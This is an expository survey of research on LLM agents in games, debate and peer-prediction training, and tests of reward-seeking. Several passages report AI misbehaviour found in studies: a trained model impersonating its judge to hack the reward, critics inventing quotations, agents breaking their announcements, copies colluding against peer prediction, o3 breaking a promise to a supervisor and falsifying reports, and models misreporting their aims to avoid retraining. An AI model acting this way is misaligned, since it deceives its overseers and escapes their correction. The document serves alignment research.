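In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured learning regret in a repeated choice between two actions. Before each round, they showed the model the loss each action would have caused in every earlier round. The model gave a probability for each action, and its loss for the round was the probability-weighted average of the two losses. They asked the model to use the history but did not mention regret. Some loss sequences were random, while others followed a straight line or a wave.

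A finite experiment cannot show that average regret goes to zero, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first counts the rounds in which average regret fell. If falls were no more likely than rises, the probability of at least s falls in T − 1 comparisons would be at most

2^−(T−1) · Σₖ₌ₛ^(T−1) C(T−1, k).

For example, this is about 0.011 with 25 rounds and 18 falls. The second test fits the line log(regret) = β log t + constant. A β below 1 suggests that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

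A learner that never stops making mistakes can pass both tests. If its total regret after t rounds is t + 1, its average regret is 1 + 1/t, which falls every round, and the fitted β is slightly below 1. But its total regret still grows by 1 every round.

GPT-4 passed in most cases, sometimes with less regret than standard no-regret algorithms. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only each action's total loss so far. Its β was between 0.83 and 0.86 for three of the four kinds of sequence, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for a standard algorithm. Doubling the number of rounds cuts average regret by 24% at a β of 0.60, but by only 10% at 0.85.

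On two kinds of loss sequence, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to time for either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the better action alternated, but the losses were noisy. GPT-4 had handled exact alternation by predicting the next step. In the second, they looked at the model's probabilities and then gave a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A model that puts all its probability on one action in each round loses 10 every time, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average.

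Summarising the history could also worsen performance. When the losses alternated for a while and then settled, GPT-4 did better than any fixed action if given every round, but had much higher regret than standard algorithms if given only totals.

Park and colleagues trained small transformers directly to reduce regret, and these handled both of the sequences that GPT-4 had failed on. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that this kind of training can lead a very simple model to smoothed fictitious play, a known learning rule that favours the actions that would have done best so far. These results do not establish whether the training would work as well on a large language model.

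Low regret does not imply cooperation. Park and colleagues also found low regret in most of their repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But with the payoffs above, two players who always cooperate each have a learning regret of 5 − 3 = 2 per round, while a player who always defects has none. GPT-4's continued defection after the other player defected was therefore nearly optimal by this measure.

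### Six games with a promise before each move

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, added announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, each with four steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their intended actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
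3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
4. Each agent sees everyone's actions and payoffs, then rates how far it trusts each of the others from 1 to 5. The ratings and short comments go into its next planning prompt.

The prompts never include the number of rounds, so the agents cannot reason backwards from the last round. Agents can make announcements without a payoff penalty and are not bound by them.

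The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol bar: go out or stay home; going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
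| Tragedy of the commons: catch 0–5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: volunteer or not; everyone loses 5 if nobody does | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods: give 0–5 tokens to a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link: choose an effort of 0–5; the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75%) |

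The rates run from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama. Shi and colleagues attribute this whole range to a single model, but the widest range for any one model is Llama's, from 10.1% to 98.6%.

Some of the variation fits the incentives. In the diner's dilemma, an expensive dish brings 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, so ordering it leaves the diner 3.8 better off whatever the others order or the diner has announced. In the weakest-link game, nobody gains by misleading the others. Claude kept every announcement there, while GPT and Llama broke 57% and 72% of theirs in the first round but only about 10% in the last.

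Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, the behavior of both GPT and Llama agents counts as almost total deception. GPT agents typically announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, earning 2.00 each, while Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each.

Greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation either. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude agents broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means its agents were giving about two of their five tokens by the end. GPT's ended at 5.03, which means its agents were giving almost nothing, and they usually announced this truthfully.

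### What the private plan reveals

Comparing an agent's announcement with its action shows whether it broke its word. Its private plan helps show whether it meant to do so or changed its mind after hearing the others. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4% of GPT's broken announcements were planned. Changing its mind can be sensible there, since an agent that said it would not volunteer gets 0 instead of −5 by volunteering when nobody else will.

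A plan is text that the model produced on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect what drives the model's choices. The planning prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two should differ. Later prompts then show the agent its own plan, so the final action may match the plan because the model is following that text. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Poje and colleagues in which private deliberation increased deception, so the planning step may raise the deception rate it is meant to explain.

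An experimenter could hide the plan before the final choice, or replace it with a different one. If the action still matched a hidden plan, the plan would be better evidence of a settled intention. If the action followed a replacement, the written plan would be at least part of the action's cause. The pricing experiments with GPT-4 made such replacements and found small effects on prices.

Even if plans are poor evidence of intention, a plan that differs from an agent's announcement might warn that the agent will break the announcement. The reliability of this warning varied between games. In the diner's dilemma, GPT agents broke every announcement that differed from their plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, about 20% of GPT agents' announcements differed from their plans, but the agents kept more than nine in ten of those announcements.

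### Different models at the same table

Shi and colleagues also had different models play the diner's dilemma together. A lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62 each. Llama did worse when it announced last. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to conflicting conventions, with Llama treating announcements as commitments and GPT and Claude treating them as cheap talk (non-binding messages).

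The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues reports payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. That is the largest gap possible in the diner's dilemma, because everyone pays the same share of the bill and an expensive dish is worth 5 points more than a cheap one. The highest average gap in the paper's detailed results for that game is 4.49, for one GPT agent among four Llama agents.

Those detailed results do not fit the proposed explanation well. The payoffs imply that GPT and Claude almost always ordered expensive dishes, and that the lone Llama agent ordered a cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Given how often the majority broke its word, GPT agents must have announced cheap dishes about 79% of the time and Claude agents about 14%. If Llama had trusted announcements, it would have ordered cheap dishes more often with GPT than with Claude, but it did the opposite. And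 when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the gap reversed, with Llama earning 2.85 more. Mixing models can clearly produce large payoff gaps, but the cause is uncertain.

A gap doesn't always mean that one agent gained at another's expense. The largest one, 8.51, came from the El Farol game, where a single Claude agent went to the bar while four Llama agents stayed home. The Llama agents earned about zero, as they did in all-Llama groups. In the diner's dilemma, however, replacing one Llama agent with a Claude agent that announced first lowered the remaining Llama agents' average payoff from 2.99 to 1.95.

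The mixed groups also work as a rough best-response test. An agent in an all-Llama group earned 2.99 by ordering cheap dishes. A GPT agent in the same position earned 4.15 when it announced first and 6.31 when it announced last. The Llama agents did not punish the GPT agent enough to remove this gain, so their cooperation was not an equilibrium over ten rounds.

### A theorem about agents that learn and respond

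Kang proves that, under certain conditions, reasoning agents approach equilibrium if they play long enough. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponents might be following, and updates the probability of each one after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities, and plays a best response to it over the rest of the game. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because language models generate their answers by sampling.

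Acting on a single draw costs the agent at most

1 − Σ p(g)²,

where p(g) is the probability it gives to strategy g and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it considers two strategies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the agent's choice gets closer to a true best response, its forecasts of the others' play become accurate, and the two together bring play close to equilibrium.

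The main version of the theorem assumes that:

- the game never ends, players discount the future, and everyone sees every action and knows the payoffs;
- the opponents' true strategy is on the agent's list;
- experience eventually rules out every wrong strategy that would call for a different response;
- the agent carries out the plan it selects;
- the game is not one of a class in which learning and best responding can conflict.

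Under these conditions, play almost surely ends up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy. A further result covers agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy observations. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds play takes to get close to equilibrium, so it cannot be used to predict whether ten rounds are enough.

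The second assumption is hard to satisfy because the opponents are learning too, so their strategy has to specify how they will respond to every possible history. If a company replaced the model behind an opponent halfway through the game, the agent's list would have to include a strategy that included that change.

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium. For the last column, Kang described a particular cooperative strategy in the prompt and told each agent to expect it from the other.

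| Method | Any equilibrium action | The cooperative path in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, with reasoning off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in every game |
| Predict the opponent's next move, then respond | 100% in every game | 0% in every game |
| Sample a strategy, then plan ahead | 100% in every game | 99.5–100% |

The criterion in the middle column is easy to meet, because mutual defection counts as a success in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang attributes most of these successes to equilibria of a single round, in which no player has learning regret. This is indirect evidence that a newer model can do well by Park and colleagues' standard in small games, at least after a long run.

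The last column supports the planning method more than the claim that ordinary models reason this way. In that method, the model only guessed its opponent's strategy, and a program then simulated the possible replies and picked the best. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the planning method followed the cooperative path 73–79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the other two methods.

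### Why equilibrium need not mean honesty

In the diner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for everyone to announce a cheap dish, order an expensive one and ignore the others' announcements. Switching to a cheap dish would lower a diner's payoff by 3.8, and announcing the truth would gain nothing because the others ignore it. The all-GPT groups came close to this equilibrium. The all-Claude groups also ordered expensive dishes and earned the same 2.00, but after the first round they kept most of their announcements. In equilibrium the diners order expensive dishes, but their announcements can be true or false.

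Repetition adds equilibria, including some in which sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate. Kang's theorem does not predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, and the agents in Kang's experiments could not make announcements. Even if one extended the theorem to treat announcements as extra moves, agents could still converge to the equilibrium in which every announcement is false.

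Shi and colleagues suggest testing penalties for broken announcements. In the diner's dilemma, if nobody acts on the announcements, even a small fine would make a diner who orders an expensive dish better off announcing it than announcing a cheap one. The announcements would then be honest, but the diners would still order expensive dishes and earn 2.00 each instead of the 3.00 they would earn if they all ordered cheap ones.

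## Models trained by debate and by peer prediction

A fine for broken announcements works only if somebody can compare the announcement with what happened. Developers who train language models often can't make such a check because the answers are too long or too difficult to verify. They have another model grade the answers and train on the grades, but the trained model can then learn to produce bad answers that get high grades. Debate and peer prediction are mechanisms designed to prevent this. Both use other models' outputs to set the reward, and both come with proofs that honesty earns more reward under stated conditions. Training is a demanding test of those conditions because every update moves the model towards whatever earned more reward, honest or not.

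### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who could not have solved the problem decides who wins. They reasoned that a false answer must rest on at least one false step, and that the opponent can steer the debate towards that step until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle directly.

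Whether debate works depends on what the debaters can compute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier results. The 2018 proof assumes unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the false step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. A 2024 protocol worked for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a narrow class of problems. A 2025 protocol called prover–estimator debate covered a wider class with a weaker guarantee. It ensures correct results only on average over many questions, and only in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The second debater has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy of the first, but the reply depends on the strategy, so a critic in training would have to find a new one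 each time its opponent changed strategy.

All these proofs take human judgement of simple questions as given. A judge who falls for confident language is outside their scope.

### Honesty against any opponent

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate, with a stronger guarantee. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The debate then goes as follows:

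1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, one per paper, and says which are true. Her answers must add up to her original claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way.
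4. After d levels, a human judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a small optimisation problem. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and choose the weights to minimise their total:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every set B of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion.

Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, overturning the majority takes 17 reversals. Each of the 66 sub-claims gets a weight tᵢ of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too, so Bob's random pick finds a false one at least 26% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support her, a single error could overturn the result. Then ρ is 50, and Bob might find the error only 2% of the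 time. Limiting ρ to 4 would therefore allow the first argument but not the second.

If Alice gives a wrong answer, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), however she argues. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch her 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the human questions and observe the answers.

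An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can solve the sub-claims and find a way to split the problem within the limit. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false, and he chooses the same way however Alice lies. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, the counterpart of strategy-proofness in an auction. An equilibrium guarantee, like average-case incentive compatibility, would cover only opponents who play their equilibrium strategies.

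The protocol penalizes honest debaters with fragile arguments. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, so under a limit of 4 Alice would lose even with a valid proof. The incentive to be honest can also be weak. In the three-level example, a liar survives a single debate up to 63 times in 64, so honesty may raise the chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points. A learner could take a long time to detect such a small difference unless the trainer repeats each debate many times before giving a reward. The result is a theorem, and nobody has yet reported training models on this protocol.

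### How debaters win without evidence

Debates between models that were not trained to debate often look quite different. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prompted pairs of such models to debate whether an answer by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In competitive debates, where each side had to win over a judge, debaters presented the task's requirements as if they were evidence and made overconfident claims. In debates that aimed at consensus, the typical fault was that debaters nearly copied each other's arguments.

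The score was F2, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini scored 81 alone and Llama 3.1 70B scored 77. When the two debated competitively, with GPT-4o mini also acting as judge, the score dropped to 62. A consensus debate scored 82. The lowest competitive score was 25, from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 82 and 74 alone.

F2 weights recall more heavily than precision, so it favors checkers that flag many answers. If 60% of the answers contain errors, a checker that flags every answer scores 88. In competitive debate, one side always argues that there is no error, which is bound to lower the F2 score somewhat. But F1, which weights precision and recall equally, also fell from about 75 to 32 for the pair with DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of score explains only part of the drop.

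Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a model of cheap talk. If a debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, there is an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and a rational judge ignores them. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over having no debate. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, because their protocol ends with a direct check of one claim, and Alice's answers determine which claims she may have to defend.

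Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate as a remedy. They instruct the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and a program checks that quotations are exact. This scored 84 for GPT-4o mini and Llama, slightly better than consensus. However, instructing debaters to seek the truth assumes that they will adopt that aim, whereas a mechanism is supposed to give them an incentive to pursue it. To reward the same conduct in training, a developer would have to measure how much each message reveals about the right answer, which the developer doesn't know.

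### Training a critic along with the model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters by reinforcement learning to see whether a critic can stop a model from fooling its judge. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure the results but not to train the debaters.

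In the baseline, a model called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob first wrote a short attack on the solution. Alice and Bob were the same model with different prompts, and training on both roles updated the same weights. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. A third version provided an approximate ceiling by rewarding Alice for matching the known answer.

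| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% | Held steady |
| The known answer | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Peak accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

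They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading because if 74% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 74% of the time without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. In the baseline, the judge's correlation fell steadily while Alice's reward rose, but with debate the correlation stayed stable for much longer.

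The baseline model learned crude ways to win. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, but still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Bob's conduct is less reassuring. Under a prompt that told him to confirm correct solutions and attack only material errors, he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way under a prompt that simply told him to attack. This is because of how he is rewarded. If Alice's solution is correct and the judge would approve it eight times out of eight after a concession, Bob earns nothing by conceding. If he changes one vote by quibbling about the wording of the problem,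 he earns 0.125. Honest reporting is therefore not optimal for the critic in this game, and Bob learned to deviate from it.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. In both cases the reward had more effect than the prompt, which helped when the reward favoured correct answers and hurt when it favoured quibbling.

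In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues expect that, without such restrictions, debate training will normally teach the critic to exploit the judge. They cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections while the solver's accuracy rose.

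Matters got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the stronger judge, though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

Cross-play gave some evidence that the contest had stabilized. The researchers paired each version of Alice with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both players improved at first, and after about 40% of the run the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign that the players' strategies were cycling. But these critics all came from the same training run. A critic trained separately might find weaknesses in Alice's solutions that this Bob never learned to attack.

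### Freedom within a correct verdict

Even when a debate always ends in the right verdict, the debaters have some choice about how to reach it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about. Every statement may be accurate and the verdict correct, yet the debater has influenced what the judge believes about the maintenance.

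They analyse this in the 2024 protocol for debaters with limited computing power. At each of T steps in a computation, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the other may challenge the report. The judge rejects a challenged report if it seems to be wrong by at least 1/(4d), where d is about 150 in the most favourable case and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. The reporting debater can use this tolerance to signal whether a hidden fact is true, by shifting every report up by Δ if it is and down by Δ if it is not.

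If Δ is below 1/(16d), the shift barely affects the debater's chance of winning. But the information it conveys about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of that fact. With d at 150, the limit on Δ is about 0.0004. Ignoring constants, a shift of that size takes nearly 6 million steps to produce a clear signal, so this channel matters only in very long debates. A debater writing in ordinary language has far more freedom in what it selects and emphasises, but the theorem does not measure the effect of that freedom.

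Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last W steps, which exposes consistent shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch the shift of 1/(16d). The debater can respond with a smaller shift, which still conveys information of order T/(d²W). The window therefore has to grow with the length of the debate, which increases the judge's work.

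### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction needs no judge of who is right. It scores an answer by how much it helps a third party, the expert, to predict what another participant will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. The participant whose answer is being scored is the source, the other is the target, and

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

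where both probabilities come from the expert. Each participant takes a turn as source for every target, and its scores add up.

Suppose two models check a proof. Both find it valid 75% of the time and both find it flawed 15% of the time. In the remaining 10% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be the one that finds a flaw. The expert's predictions are based on these figures, so before it receives the source's answer, it assigns an 80% probability to the target answering "valid".

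| Source says | Target says | Expert's probability for the target's answer, before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Flawed | 20%, then 75% | 1.32 |
| Flawed | Valid | 80%, then 25% | −1.16 |
| Valid | Valid | 80%, then 94% | 0.16 |
| Valid | Flawed | 20%, then 6% | −1.16 |

Suppose the source has found a flaw and the target is honest. The target will then report a flaw with probability 0.75, so an honest report from the source scores 0.70 on average. Saying "valid" would score −0.83, although it is the more common answer. A source that believes the proof is valid scores 0.08 by saying so and −1.01 by lying. The scheme therefore rewards an unusual answer if the source can expect others to have noticed the same thing, rather than simply rewarding agreement with the usual view.

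Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, taken from earlier work, generalises this. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The mechanism is thus incentive compatible on average but not strategy-proof.

A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as they come from a common population and differ by a limited amount. Honesty is then optimal to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

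(16(I + L)/ε) · log( (I + L)/ε + |A|/δ ).

I is the limit on how much one answer can reveal about another, L is the limit on how far beliefs differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I + L is 2, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a yes-or-no question requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same formula gives more than a million of each. The experiments used far smaller groups, so their success has to be judged from their results alone.

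### A small expert and larger liars

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the model without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 fields. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

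This restored most of the lost accuracy. An ordinary language-model judge worked less well, even with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests of how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to the expert's predictions and lowers the source's score more.

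Peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers when the expert had 500 million parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. An ordinary judge of the larger size reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out whether the method works for a given expert and subject.

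Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone. In the example of the proof, if two participants both always say "flawed", whatever they think, each scores 1.32 every time, compared with an average of 0.20 for honesty. Neither can gain by leaving the arrangement, since saying "valid" against a partner who says "flawed" scores −1.16. This is compatible with the theorem because an expert in equilibrium would take the arrangement into account and predict "flawed" with certainty beforehand, which would make the score zero. The colluders gain only if the expert keeps predicting as though they were honest, and the expert in the training experiment was a fixed model.

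Qiu and colleagues' tests provide only indirect evidence on this. They varied how many of four participants were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants generally still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers. The deceivers shared a prompt but had not been trained together to raise their scores. Models trained on the scores could develop a shared code or a stock answer on their own, and this would be particularly easy for copies of one model.

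### When the reward changes the agent

Standard mechanism design treats each participant's type as fixed. An auction payment, for example, changes what a bidder does but not how much it values the item. A training reward, however, alters the model itself. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, makes the same point about economic theory, noting that training can modify an AI's utility function in response to its earlier actions.

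A model rewarded for honest answers might come to value honesty, or it might come to value whatever its grader rewards. The two would behave identically as long as the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test that separates them, which they set out in full in a paper called *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It has three steps:

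1. Write two large sets of invented documents. In one, the grader used in training rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that it absorbs the claims as background knowledge.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they do what the grader supposedly wants.

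The grader's and users' preferences have to change together, because if the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might follow it on the assumption that users shared it. The researchers put the claim in documents instead of a prompt because a model that read it in a prompt might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

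| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Results were similar on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. The team also tested harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 kinds of coding task. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average over the training run. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

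To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the leadership and one the users. The test identified the grader and leadership models on all four kinds of task they tried. On three of the four, it showed the user model siding slightly with the grader over users. They attribute this to weak training of that model, whose original version already leaned towards the grader. The rise over o3's training is therefore stronger evidence than the exact level at any one point. Neither describes the released o3, which also had safety training.

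In debate and peer prediction, an incentive-compatible reward can therefore produce honest behaviour in training without producing an honest model. A model that tries to satisfy its grader would tell the truth in a well-designed debate because the truth wins. If it came to believe that nobody was scoring its answers, or that the score depended on something else, the proof of incentive compatibility would no longer apply to its behaviour.

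A developer could instead keep the incentives in place after training. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat a model's preferences as an unknown type that emerged from training, and ask which rewards would make the model both report honestly and act as instructed. In one example, agents report on one another. A scoring rule similar to peer prediction makes honest reports optimal, and a further reward cancels whatever each agent would privately gain by disobeying. In principle, these rewards can achieve any outcome, provided that agents with different aims also hold different beliefs about the others.

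Bergemann and colleagues present this as a benchmark. It assumes that rewards cost nothing and can be as large as necessary, that the agent weighs them against its other aims on a single scale, and that those aims are settled before the mechanism starts. If the developer later retrains the model on its reports, a model that understands this has a new reason to misreport, because an honest account of its aims could lead the developer to change them.
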